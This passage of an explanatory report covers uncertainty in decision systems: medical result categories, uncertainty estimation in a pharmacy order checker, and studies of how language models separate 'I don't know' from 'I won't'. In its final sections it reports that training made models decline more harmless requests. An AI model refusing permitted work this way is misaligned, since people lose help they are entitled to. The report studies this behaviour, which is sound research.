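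The grey zone also missed Landsheer's targets, which were a 95% chance of being a carrier after a positive result and a 5% chance after a negative one. The actual figures were 90% and 7%. The method calculates the likelihood ratio of a positive result as though every carrier above the lower cut-off were also above the upper one, but some are in between. A designer who uses this method should check the error rates on the cases the system answers.

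Shinkins surveyed British general practitioners for a doctoral thesis, *The Evaluation and Expansion of Methodologies Relating to the Reporting and Analyses*, and they found separate thresholds for ruling a disease in and out more helpful than a single threshold.

The pharmacy's cut-offs of 5% and 60% create a grey zone as well, and orders A and B are both in it.

### Categories that come with an action

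Some medical specialties assign each kind of inconclusive result a name, a cancer risk and a recommended next step. Radiologists report mammograms with BI-RADS, a system from the American College of Radiology, and pathologists report cells from thyroid lumps with the Bethesda System. The risks below come from the 2013 edition of BI-RADS and the 2023 edition of the Bethesda System.

| Category | Meaning | Risk of cancer | Usual next step |
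|---|---|---|---|
| BI-RADS 0 | Incomplete mammogram | None given | Take more images or compare with earlier ones |
| BI-RADS 3 | Probably benign | At most 2% | Repeat the imaging in about six months |
| BI-RADS 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | At least 95% | Biopsy |
| Bethesda I | Nondiagnostic | 13% (range 5–20%) | Repeat the needle biopsy |
| Bethesda III | Atypia of undetermined significance | 22% (range 13–30%) | Repeat the biopsy, test the cells' genes, monitor the lump, or operate |

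BI-RADS 0 means that the radiologist has not finished the assessment and will give one of the other categories once the extra images arrive, so it is not the lowest point on the scale that runs up to 5. BI-RADS 3 is a finished assessment in which the radiologist has seen enough to judge that cancer is unlikely. The repeat imaging is meant to catch the few cases in which that judgement is wrong.

The two Bethesda categories differ in the same way. In category I, the needle did not collect enough usable cells. In category III, the pathologist has enough cells, but they look abnormal without being clearly benign or malignant. The risk ranges overlap, so a lump in category I can be as likely to be cancer as one in category III. Repeating the needle biopsy is the obvious choice for a category I lump. In category III, another sample may well contain the same ambiguous cells, so doctors also consider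 genetic tests and surgery.

A nondiagnostic sample is not reassuring either. *Real-world EUROCRINE® registry data challenge the reliability of Bethesda cytopathology* reports that under the 2017 edition of the Bethesda system, the risk of cancer was 5–10% for a nondiagnostic sample and 0–3% for a benign one. A clinic that recorded nondiagnostic samples as negative would miss cancers.

The published risks are only a starting point. *Thyroid Nodules with Nuclear Atypia of Undetermined Significance (AUS-Nuclear)* notes that the cancer risk in category III differs several-fold between medical centres, and finds that it is about twice as high when the abnormality is in the cell nucleus as when it is elsewhere. The European Thyroid Association (2023) advises clinics to calculate the risks from their own patients. A hospital that buys an order checker with ready-made categories should likewise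 calculate the risk in each category from its own data.

Genetic tests produce another kind of inconclusive result. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG, 2026) lists five classes of genetic variant: pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign and benign. A variant of uncertain significance is a valid result, because the laboratory has read the gene correctly and would find the same variant if it read the gene again. But the variant's effect is unknown, and learning it requires experiments or evidence from other people who carry the variant.

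Guidelines tell doctors not to act on such a variant alone. The NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Results* describes a 57-year-old man with advanced prostate cancer and an uncertain variant in BRCA2, a gene linked to several cancers, and advises that the finding is unlikely to affect his treatment. *From Genomics to Precision Cardiology* similarly reports that in heart disease, an uncertain variant should not by itself lead to an irreversible step such as implanting a defibrillator or listing the patient for a transplant.

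When a genetic test finds a variant of uncertain significance, the next step is often to wait. *Canadian Recommendations for Germline Genetic Testing of Patients with Breast Cancer* advises telling patients how to follow up, because laboratories may later reclassify the variant. *Influence of Variant of Uncertain Significance (VUS) Genetic Testing Results on Mastectomy Choice* (Nunez, Govind and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of reclassification in cancer genes, in which 88.7% of patients had their variant downgraded to benign or likely benign and 11.3% had it upgraded. Treating every uncertain variant as harmful would therefore usually be wrong.

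### When clinicians treat "uncertain" as "positive"

Kurian, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Gaps in Incorporating Germline Genetic Testing Into Treatment Decision-Making*, surveyed 377 American surgeons who treated breast cancer. Half of those who saw the fewest such patients managed an uncertain BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant the same way as a harmful one, as did 24% of those who saw the most.

The effect of uncertain results on patients' surgery is less clear. Kurian and colleagues also surveyed women with cancer in one breast who had taken a genetic test. Among those at average risk of carrying a harmful mutation, an estimated 85% of women with such a mutation had both breasts removed, compared with 51% of those with an uncertain variant and 42% of those with no mutation. The rate for uncertain variants was much closer to the rate for no mutation, and the nine-point gap between them could easily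 be chance, because the whole survey included only about 60 women with uncertain variants.

Nunez and colleagues found a larger effect at a single centre in Florida, among 326 women who could have had the tumour alone removed. Of the 91 with an uncertain variant, 23 (25%) had both breasts removed, compared with 35 of the 235 (15%) with a negative result. Adjusted for age, cancer stage and other factors, the odds of having both removed were 2.2 times as high in the uncertain group (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 4.4). For most such patients, the bigger operation doubles the risk of complications without improving survival. The researchers could not find out what the surgeons had told the women about their results, so the cause might be poor explanations, patients' anxiety or something else.

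The best evidence suggests otherwise. Nielsen, Russell and colleagues, in *Utilization of Cancer Screening, Prevention, and Treatment in Women* (2025), analysed insurance claims for 50,657 women who had genetic tests between 2015 and 2023. Among the 22,699 with breast cancer, those with uncertain variants had no more surgery than those with negative results. Among the women without cancer, the only difference was that those with uncertain variants had slightly more mammograms. Because this study is larger than the Florida one, it is a better guide to average practice. Mistakes may still be common in clinics that see few such patients. Surgeons at those clinics gave the most worrying survey answers, although the survey is about a decade old.

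Treating an uncertain result as positive is sometimes the right policy. Shinkins and colleagues discuss a study of CT scans for bladder cancer in which 10 of the 111 patients with inconclusive scans had cancer, compared with 8 of the 505 with negative scans. Doctors would follow up an inconclusive scan the same way as a positive one, by examining the inside of the bladder with a rigid telescope. That examination can show whether the patient has cancer, whereas removing a healthy breast doesn't resolve any uncertainty and can't be undone.

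The pharmacy faces the same choice whenever it blocks an order because it doesn't know enough. If it blocked order B and did nothing more, 60% of such patients would go without a drug that was almost certainly safe for them. Holding the order for an hour while the laboratory measures kidney function would do far less harm, unless the patient needs the drug at once.

### What these categories cannot cover

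The medical categories for test results cover only the "unknown" cases in a routing system, because they describe what doctors know about a patient, not what anyone is allowed to do. Doctors record their reasons for withholding a treatment separately, as contraindications.

Order C comes from a prescriber with no authority to order the drug. If the staff database fails to respond, the result is uninterpretable and the system should try again. But once the database confirms that the prescriber has no authority, a likelihood ratio can't show whether the hospital should have granted it.

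Uncertain genetic variants are easy to misread because their label comes with a rule. The label, "of uncertain significance," describes the evidence. Guideline committees added the rule, "Do not operate on this alone," and could change it without learning anything new about the variant. A routing system that copies this arrangement should store the category and the rule in separate fields, so that the hospital can revise one without changing the other.

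For the unknown half, the categories carry over to the prescription checker fairly directly.

| Kind of result | What the checker finds | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Nobody has measured kidney function | Order the test |
| Uninterpretable | The laboratory rejected a damaged blood sample | Take a new sample |
| Intermediate | The bedside test raises the risk of harm from 30% to 49% | Have a pharmacist weigh it with the patient's age and other medicines |
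| Indeterminate | The bedside test leaves the risk at 30% | Order the laboratory test |
| Of uncertain significance | The patient takes a new drug, and nobody knows how it interacts with this one | Ask a specialist, and check again when data appear |

Order A does not belong in this table, because no available test would change its risk.

If the laboratory rejects two samples in a row from the same patient, the checker should also stop asking for new ones and refer the order to a pharmacist, who can choose another way to measure kidney function. The cause may be the patient's blood rather than how the samples were handled, much as a calcified valve spoils repeated ultrasounds.

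## Detecting that a classifier does not know

A missing kidney test is easy to detect because it leaves a blank in the patient's record. But even when the record is complete, the system may be unable to judge the order, for example because it has never processed one like it. The pharmacy's risk score comes from a classifier, a program that learns from past cases how to sort new ones into classes, here "safe" and "harmful". The classifier gives a probability for any order it receives, but that probability does not show how much evidence supports it.

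### Two beliefs with the same average

Suppose two drugs each have an estimated 50% chance of harming a certain kind of patient. No such patient has taken the first drug, so its estimate is only the midpoint between 0% and 100%. The hospital has records of 98 such patients who took the second drug, 49 of whom came to harm.

A beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), can describe both beliefs. Its mean is a / (a + b), and its standard deviation is

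√(ab / (a + b + 1)) / (a + b).

The belief about the first drug is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate of harm as equally likely. In Beta(a, b), each patient who comes to harm adds 1 to a, and each patient who doesn't adds 1 to b, so the belief about the second drug is Beta(50, 50). Both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.29 for the first drug and 0.05 for the second. If five more patients took each drug and all of them came to harm, the estimate would rise to 6/7, or 86%, for the first drug and to 55/105, or 52%, for the second.

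Uncertainty about a probability is called second-order uncertainty. It doesn't matter if the pharmacy must decide on a single order immediately, because the expected harm is the same for both drugs. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a standard introduction, notes that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to someone forced to decide. It does matter if the pharmacy can wait for more evidence, or if it will apply the same decision to many patients. If 100 patients took the second drug, roughly 36 to 64 of them would probably be harmed. If 100 took the first, every number of harmed patients from 0 to 100 would be equally likely.

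### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

Researchers usually call uncertainty epistemic if more data would reduce it and aleatoric if more data would not. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) explains the difference with an unfamiliar coin. After a few flips, you don't know whether the coin is fair, but you could find out by flipping it more. Even if you knew it was fair, you still could not predict the next flip.

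A common way to estimate the two is to train several models on the same task, known as an ensemble, and compare their predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. With two classes, it runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for a 50% one. The entropy of the models' average prediction splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of each model + disagreement between models.

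If every model predicts a 50% risk for an order, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, and the method counts all of it as aleatoric because the models agree. If half the models predict 2% and the other half 98%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's own uncertainty is only 0.14 bits, so the method counts the other 0.86 bits as epistemic.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often rise and fall together. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the two estimates ranked a set of small photographs in nearly the same order, with a correlation of at least 0.88. *Position* (2025), a position paper on language-model agents, reports that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones, although unfamiliarity is supposed to produce epistemic uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic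 Uncertainty* (2024) attributes part of the problem to terminology, because researchers use these two words for many concepts.

Some of the overlap is real, since a case can be both noisy and poorly covered by the data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built tasks in which they knew the true uncertainty of each kind. Under one common definition, the true aleatoric and epistemic values had an average correlation of 0.42. Across the 17 methods they tested, the correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic. The tasks involved predicting quantities, so the figures may differ for classifiers.

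Separate estimates don't yet improve decisions much either. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found only two datasets on which they clearly could. The best combination of a method's two estimates typically reduced the gap to ideal decisions by 4% on one dataset and 9% on the other, compared with the method's best single estimate.

The definition also fits order B badly. Another million records of patients whose kidneys were never measured would leave its risk at 30%, but one blood test would change it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a related result. Training data from one setting may never reduce the uncertainty about another, however much is collected, even when a single observation from the other setting would remove it completely. A designer who sorts orders by whether more training data would help will therefore group order B with order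 A, which no test can resolve. It is safer to list the inputs each drug requires and check whether any are missing.

### Ambiguity and novelty

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that can decline to answer, distinguishes two reasons for declining. In ambiguity rejection, the system declines because it can't reliably tell which class a case of this kind belongs to. The classes may overlap, the model may be too simple, or an important input may be missing. In novelty rejection, the system declines because the case is too different from anything in its training data. A broken sensor, a gradual change in the cases that arrive, or deliberate manipulation can cause this.

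Order A is ambiguous because about 30 in 100 similar patients come to harm. An order for a newborn is novel if the classifier's training data covers only adults. A pharmacist can weigh the known risk of order A, but the newborn's order should go to someone who has treated newborns.

A threshold on the class probabilities, as in Chow's rule, detects ambiguity but can miss novelty entirely. Suppose the classifier has learned from adults that the risk of a certain drug depends on the dose:

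log-odds of harm = (dose in milligrams − 50) / 10.

The risk is 50% at 50 milligrams and 4.7% at 20. An order of 5 milligrams for a newborn scores 1.1%, so the system fills it, even though 5 milligrams may be a large overdose for a three-kilogram baby. The formula gives an answer for any dose and any patient, and here its most confident prediction is for the order it has the least basis to judge.

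Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an image classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the picture contains features that distinguish cats from dogs. Because the class probabilities must add up to 100% and "neither" is not an option, they only show how likely each class is relative to the other. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. On average, the classifiers also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images.

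### Ways to measure novelty

The simplest measure of novelty is the distance between a new case and the known ones, scaled by how much the known ones vary. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on the chemical measurements of white wines and then tested them on red wines. By distance, the red wine was more unusual than the white in 98% of random pairs, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers then chose red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, so distance could not separate them. The best of the 17 methods tested ranked only 67% of these pairs correctly. A classifier trained on both colours ranked 95% correctly, so the measurements still contained enough information to tell the wines apart.

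Distance also depends on what the classifier has learned to measure. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used distance to detect dogs. The method scored 54%, barely better than guessing, because the classifier's training had never required it to tell dogs from cats.

Disagreement within an ensemble is another measure, and it did best on the wines matched for distance. But models trained on the same data can be confidently wrong together. For *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed in photographs of house numbers. The models did not systematically disagree more about the house numbers. Young proves that under some training methods, disagreement shrinks to zero while the true uncertainty stays the same.

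A density model estimates how common each kind of input is in the training data, so the system can flag rare ones. Aldomà and colleagues argue that a complete account of uncertainty needs such a model, because the probability of harm given an order leaves out whether the classifier should be judging that order. Li and colleagues object that a rare input is not necessarily unfamiliar. Suppose a measurement averages 0 in familiar cases and 2 in unfamiliar ones, with the same spread. A value of −3 is very rare, but it almost certainly belongs to a familiar case. A value of 1 is common among familiar cases, but it is just as likely to come from an unfamiliar one. In one of their experiments, making a density model fit familiar images worse improved its detection of unfamiliar ones.

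In a pharmacy, flagging rare but familiar orders would do little harm, since a pharmacist may well want to see them. An unfamiliar order that looks ordinary is more dangerous. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) studied this problem by training a classifier on pictures of 50 types of aircraft and showing it 50 other types. A standard confidence threshold let through 87% of the unknown aircraft that the classifier assigned to a known type with at least 90% confidence. With a less capable image model, it had let through 48%. The better model correctly identified and accepted 50% of the familiar aircraft, up from 10%, but it was also more confident about the unfamiliar ones.

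The remedy checks whether there is enough evidence to assign the case to the proposed class. For example, the case must lie close to known members of that class and clearly closer to them than to members of any other. A case that looks familiar but fails these checks is given a separate label, "unsupported-known-like". When both methods rejected 70% of the familiar aircraft, this one let through 7% of the confident unknowns, compared with 33% for the confidence threshold. That rejection rate would be unworkable in a pharmacy, which would have to refer 70% of its ordinary orders. The improvement was smaller on pictures of birds. With 41% of the familiar birds rejected, the remedy let through 20% of the confident unknowns, compared with 26% for the threshold.

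A new slow-release version of a familiar tablet is this kind of unknown. It has the same ingredient and a similar name, but a dose that is safe in one version may be dangerous in the other. The pharmacy can detect it more easily by checking each product against a list of those in the training data and referring any that isn't listed.

A designer can also add an "anything else" class and train the classifier on examples of it. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It then recognised bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups. The extra class works only if the designer can guess what the unfamiliar cases will look like.

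### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that fit the case, and the designer chooses how often the set may leave out the right one. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use it to distinguish ambiguous cases from novel ones.

1. Set aside 99 past orders that were safe and 99 that were harmful, and keep them out of the classifier's training. These are the calibration cases.
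2. Choose a measure of how badly an order fits a label, such as its distance from the nearest training order with that label.
3. When a new order arrives, suppose that it is safe. Count how many of the 99 safe orders fit the label "safe" as badly or worse, add 1 for the new order itself, and divide by 100. The result is the p-value for "safe". If the count is 39, the p-value is 0.40.
4. Do the same for "harmful". If only 2 of the 99 harmful orders fit their label as badly, the p-value is 0.03.
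5. Keep every label whose p-value is above the cut-off, here 10%.

| p-value for "safe" | p-value for "harmful" | Labels kept | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.03 | Safe | Act: fill the order |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | Safe, harmful | Ambiguous |
| 0.02 | 0.04 | None | Unlike the data |

If only "harmful" remained, the system would also act, by blocking the order.

If a new order is safe and comes from the same source as the 99 safe ones, it is equally likely to hold any place when all 100 are ranked by how badly they fit. It therefore has a 10% chance of being among the ten worst, which is the only case in which the procedure drops the right label. The same holds for harmful orders, so the 10% cut-off guarantees that the set contains the right label about 90% of the time.

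The guarantee covers the sets and not the definite answers. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set always is. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that the error rate among single-label answers is therefore

(cut-off − share of empty sets) / share of single-label sets.

If 2% of orders get no label, 40% get one and 58% get both, the error rate among single-label answers is (10% − 2%) / 40% = 20%. A designer who took the 10% cut-off as the error rate for filled and blocked orders would underestimate it by half.

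An empty set is also weaker evidence of novelty than the table suggests, because up to 10% of ordinary orders can produce one. The reading depends on the cut-off too. At a cut-off of 1%, the order with p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 would keep both labels and count as ambiguous. The system should therefore store the p-values along with the reading. The larger p-value, known as the credibility, measures how well the order fits its best label, whatever the cut-off.

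The choice of measure in step 2 matters even more. If the designer measures fit by the classifier's own probability, the newborn's order, with a 1.1% risk, fits "safe" better than most adult orders do, and the system fills it. If the designer uses distance instead, and the inputs include age and weight, the order is far from every known case and gets no label. The probability measure can also leave a familiar order without a label. If the classifier gives nearly all the calibration orders probabilities close to 0% or 100%, an order scored at 50% fits both labels badly, and the set comes out empty even if the evidence merely conflicts.

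Even with a good measure, the guarantee holds only on average. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a system can reach 90% by covering familiar cases while systematically failing on unseen ones. If newborns account for 1% of orders and the prediction set is wrong for every newborn, 91% coverage of adults still meets the 90% target.

The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so that shuffling them all together would make no difference. Novel cases break this assumption. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that when models that predict chronic kidney disease were applied to a new patient population, their sets contained the right label only 22–25% of the time instead of the intended 90%. The sets were rarely empty, and two of the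 models produced single-label sets for at least 99% of the patients. Under the table above, most of these novel cases would count as "act", although about three quarters of the answers were wrong. Checking a sample of sets against the true outcomes would reveal this failure, but only after the outcomes are known.

A system can also detect why a classifier does not know and then discard the reason. In *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting under Future Uncertainty*, Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025) check a case for novelty and then for ambiguity, but their final output is a single flag that is on if either check fails. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses conformal prediction with the same 10% cut-off and abstains in the same way whether the set is empty or holds several labels. Each system would need only one more field to keep the reason.

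### A separate output for rule violations

None of these methods would stop order C. It resembles many safe orders, the members of an ensemble would agree on it, and conformal prediction would return the correct label, "safe". The system needs a separate output to record that the prescriber has no authority.

If the rule depends on a recorded fact, such as whether the prescriber is on a list, the system can look that fact up. Other rules require judgement. For example, if the hospital bars a diabetes drug for cosmetic weight loss, the system may have to infer the purpose of an order from the doctor's notes. It then needs a second classifier, trained on orders that somebody has labelled "permitted" or "barred" under that rule.

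The second classifier has uncertainty of its own. The notes may point both ways, or a new clinic may write notes unlike any in the training data. Conformal prediction works here too, with "permitted" and "barred" as the labels. The complete output might look like this:

| Order | Risk of harm | Missing input | Like past orders? | Barred by a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | None | Yes | No |
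| B | 30% | Kidney test | Yes | No |
| C | 2% | None | Yes | Yes |
| Newborn's order | 1.1% | None | No | No |
| Diabetes drug, purpose unclear | 2% | None | Yes | Ambiguous |

Lenders and colleagues built a classifier that withholds uncertain or discriminatory predictions, and it also keeps the two checks separate. But if a prediction fails both checks, the system reverses it, on the grounds that it was probably wrong. A pharmacy should not copy this step, because reversing an uncertain "harmful" label would mean filling an order that may be harmful.

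Separate outputs for "unknown" and "forbidden" are reliable only if the training labels distinguish the two. Suppose the pharmacy's old log records only whether a pharmacist filled or held each order. Pharmacists held every order for drug D that lacked a kidney result, because they were unsure, and every order for drug E from junior doctors, because a rule barred it. A classifier trained on this log will learn both patterns and give each kind of order a close to 100% probability of being held.

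As with orders A and B, neither a threshold nor better calibration can separate the two kinds of order, because pharmacists held both and the log records only "held", without the reason. An engineer could try to recover the reason by examining which inputs drove each prediction, but would need to know the true reason for at least some orders to check the result.

The merged log is also harder to correct. If the hospital later allows junior doctors to order drug E, the labels based on the old ban will be out of date, while those based on missing tests will still be right. If an order had both problems, nobody can tell from the log whether the pharmacist would have held it under the new rule.

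A single column with three labels, "fill", "unsure" and "barred", is better but still forces pharmacists to choose one label when two apply. Suppose an order lacks a kidney result and also comes from someone without authority. If pharmacists label half of such orders "unsure" and half "barred", the classifier will give each label a 50% probability. A system that needs 80% confidence to act on a label will act on neither, although both problems are certain. Separate yes-or-no columns for "unsure" and "barred" avoid this.

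There is some evidence that separate labels help. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) trained one output on the model's prediction errors and another on how ambiguous the labels were, using a separate part of the model for each. Across five benchmarks, the two estimates became much less correlated, and the predictions stayed about as accurate. Both outputs estimate uncertainty, so the result supports a separate output for violations only by analogy.

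The label "unsure" should be temporary, because it describes the evidence the pharmacist had at the time. If the kidney result arrives an hour later and the patient takes the drug without trouble, the log should record the order as safe, with a note that a test was missing at first. The violation column should stay at "permitted". If someone enters "barred" there because the order was held, the second classifier will learn that a missing test breaks a rule.

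## Whether language models keep "I don't know" apart from "I won't"

A language model replies in sentences, so its output has no separate fields for "unsure" and "barred" unless somebody adds them. Suppose the pharmacy uses a language model to read each order and tell the prescriber why an order can't go ahead. The model might write "I'm sorry, I can't approve this order" both for order B, which lacks a kidney test, and for order C, whose prescriber has no authority. If the model gives a reason, the pharmacy still has to decide how far to trust that reason.

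### Separate training, similar wording

Developers usually teach abstention and refusal with different examples. In one method for teaching abstention that Wen and colleagues describe, developers find questions that a model gets wrong and train it to reply "I don't know" to them. To teach refusal, developers train the model on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. The tests differ too. Tests of abstention use factual questions and count right answers, wrong answers and questions the model declines to answer. Tests of refusal use harmful requests, which the model should decline, and harmless requests that sound similar, which it should answer.

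The replies still often look alike. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of wording: the model may say that it cannot assist, dispute the question, present several views without choosing one, answer with a warning about risk, or say that it lacks the knowledge. A model might say only "I cannot assist" either because it doesn't know the answer or because it isn't allowed to give it. In one experiment in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) counted both kinds of refusal with a program that searched for phrases such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "unfortunately", none of which shows why the model declined.

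Training for one behaviour can also change the other. Son and colleagues took three small models and trained one copy of each to abstain and another to refuse. The table shows how often each model declined trivia questions and harmless requests.

| Model | Trivia declined, originally | Trivia declined, after refusal training | Harmless requests declined, originally | Harmless requests declined, after abstention training |
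|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 17.2% | 32.3% | 26.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 40.0% | 35.3% | 54.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.2% | 41.9% | 82.8% | 68.6% |

Refusal training made all three models decline more trivia questions. Llama's share of right answers fell from 63% to 49% while its share of wrong answers hardly changed, so the extra "don't know" replies mostly replaced right answers. Abstention training made two of the three models decline more harmless requests. The exception, Gemma, already declined most of them.

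The order of training also mattered. Llama declined 15% of the harmless requests when Son and colleagues taught it to abstain first and refuse second, and 75% when they reversed the order. A hospital that retrains its assistant to admit ignorance more often should therefore check whether the assistant has started to decline permitted orders.

### Sorting the reasons for declining

Wen and colleagues' 2024 survey combines the two lines of research in one framework. A system should consider whether the question has an answer, how confident the model is in its own answer, and whether the question and the answer are compatible with human values such as safety and privacy. Each gets a score from 0 to 1. If any score is 0, the system abstains completely. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine the scores, for example with a weighted average.

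A weighted average has the same problem as a single score, since a low score for answerability and a low score for values can produce the same total. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, later looked for a separate internal pattern for each of the survey's three perspectives.

*Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals by reason. A model "cannot" do something if it lacks the skill or the information, if it can't handle the kind of input or output involved, or if the request makes no sense. It "should not" do something if, for example, the act is illegal, would invade someone's privacy, or goes against the developer's instructions. The researchers gave up on making their 16 categories mutually exclusive because they could always construct a request that belonged to several. A text-only model asked for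 an obscene picture, for instance, both cannot and should not produce it. The pharmacy's assistant, like its log, should be able to record both reasons.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared the patterns inside language models that accompany eleven kinds of refusal. The patterns for safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled those for missing abilities or missing information. The differences mainly affected how a model declined, such as by citing a policy or asking for details, and had little effect on how often it declined.

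In a third proposal from 2024, *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a model to begin each reply with a marker that means either "answer" or one of five kinds of refusal. The five kinds cover unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities, incomplete questions, questions with no definite answer, and "humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person. The model assigns each marker a probability before writing one, and the operator can set a separate threshold for each kind of refusal. Lowering a threshold makes that kind of refusal more common without retraining.

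Jain and colleagues lowered the thresholds for refusing humanizing requests and questions with no definite answer to 10%. The model then declined 90% of the humanizing requests, up from 85%, and 94% of the questions with no definite answer, up from 86%. It refused 11.9% of the questions it should have answered, barely more than the 11.6% it refused before. When the model used one marker for every kind of refusal, the same threshold led it to refuse 22.8% of the questions it should have answered. With separate markers, a hospital could make its assistant more cautious about incomplete orders without also making it refuse more of the complete ones.

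The controls were less independent for humanizing requests. When the researchers switched off the humanizing marker, the model often declined anyway under another marker. For example, it might decline a request for stock tips because it has no current prices, can't see the user's portfolio, or shouldn't give financial advice. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) report in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* that Alagharu and colleagues (2026) followed up this work. After training with a marker for each category, Alagharu's team found separable internal patterns for the categories and used them to control several kinds of refusal.

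### Directions and probes

A language model passes a prompt through a series of layers, roughly 30 to 40 in the models Son and colleagues studied. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a list of about 4,000 numbers, called activations. Researchers can compare the activations for prompts the model declines with those for prompts it answers.

A direction is the difference between two averages. Suppose, to keep it simple, that each list has only two numbers. Prompts that the model answers average (1, 1), those it declines for lack of knowledge average (3, 2), and those it declines for safety average (2, 3). The knowledge direction is then (3, 2) − (1, 1) = (2, 1), and the safety direction is (1, 2). Cosine similarity measures how well two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is

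(2 × 1 + 1 × 2) / (√5 × √5) = 4/5 = 0.8.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish two groups of prompts using only the model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain information that separates the groups, although the model may not use that information when it writes its reply.

### Son and colleagues' matched prompts

Ordinary tests of abstention and refusal differ in topic and style, so a direction taken from them may reflect those differences as well. Son and colleagues therefore wrote prompts in matched sets of four, which share a topic and most of their wording. One set asks how to find a phone number:

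| Reason to decline | Prompt to decline | Matching prompt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The number of a character in an invented novel | The number of the Library of Congress |
| Safety | The number of a named resident of the user's building | The number of the building's management office |

The study ran six models on 213 such sets, which covered 20 topics. Three of the models were those in the earlier table, and the other three were versions of them that the researchers had trained first to abstain and then to refuse. For each layer of each model, the researchers calculated a knowledge direction and a safety direction by subtracting the activations for prompts the model should answer from the activations for prompts it should decline.

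The two directions overlapped substantially. Their cosine similarity peaked in the early to middle layers at 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the model, while two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity close to 0. Son and colleagues also report that 92% to 95% of each direction's length lies along a line midway between the two, but this follows geometrically from the cosine similarity, so it isn't additional evidence. In the two-number example, the midway line runs along (1, 1) and accounts for 95% of the length of (2, 1).

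The probes showed a less symmetrical relationship. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge refusals | Knowledge refusals | 95–96% |
| Safety refusals | Safety refusals | 82–86% |
| Safety refusals | Knowledge refusals | 80–86% |
| Knowledge refusals | Safety refusals | 58–63% |

A probe trained on safety refusals did about as well on knowledge refusals as on new safety refusals. A probe trained on knowledge refusals did only a little better than guessing on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals depend more on what the two types share, while knowledge refusals depend more on a separate assessment of whether the question has a supported answer. A simpler explanation may be that the knowledge prompts mention fictional or unverifiable things, so a probe trained on them can succeed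 by recognising invented names, which doesn't help with a question about a real neighbour.

The two types of refusal separate mainly in the later layers. Son and colleagues isolated the part of the final layer's knowledge direction that it does not share with the safety direction, then measured how far each type moved along it at every layer. Both stayed near zero through most of the network and diverged only near the end. Consistent with this, the shared part in the final layer raises the scores of "sorry" and "regret" and lowers those of "yes" and "sure", while the difference between the types separates "presently" from "illegal" and "privacy". According to the researchers, a common mechanism produces the refusal, and later layers then add the reason for it.

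That sequence may be too simple. The probes' two transfer accuracies already differ in the early layers, so the two types of refusal differ somewhat well before the final layers. Late layers are also hard to interpret because their activations may only reflect the words the model is about to write. Itai and colleagues note that earlier research on refusal excluded late layers for this reason. The late separation is good evidence that these models word the two refusals differently, but weaker evidence that different processes produce them.

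The choice of prompts limits the result further. The researchers started with 269 complete sets and kept only the 213 on which all six models declined both prompts they should decline and answered both they should answer. This excluded every set that confused at least one model, about a fifth of the total. The result therefore doesn't show whether models keep "I don't know" apart from "I won't" on confusing cases, where a system that routes decisions most needs the distinction.

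The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Two newer models, with 9 and 12 billion, gave similar results, with peak similarities of 0.78 and 0.72. The researchers also got similar results when they tested one of the newer models on a separate set of 125 matched examples. But all of these models are far smaller than the strongest current ones, and each prompt was a single question with no earlier conversation.

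### Two studies from November 2026

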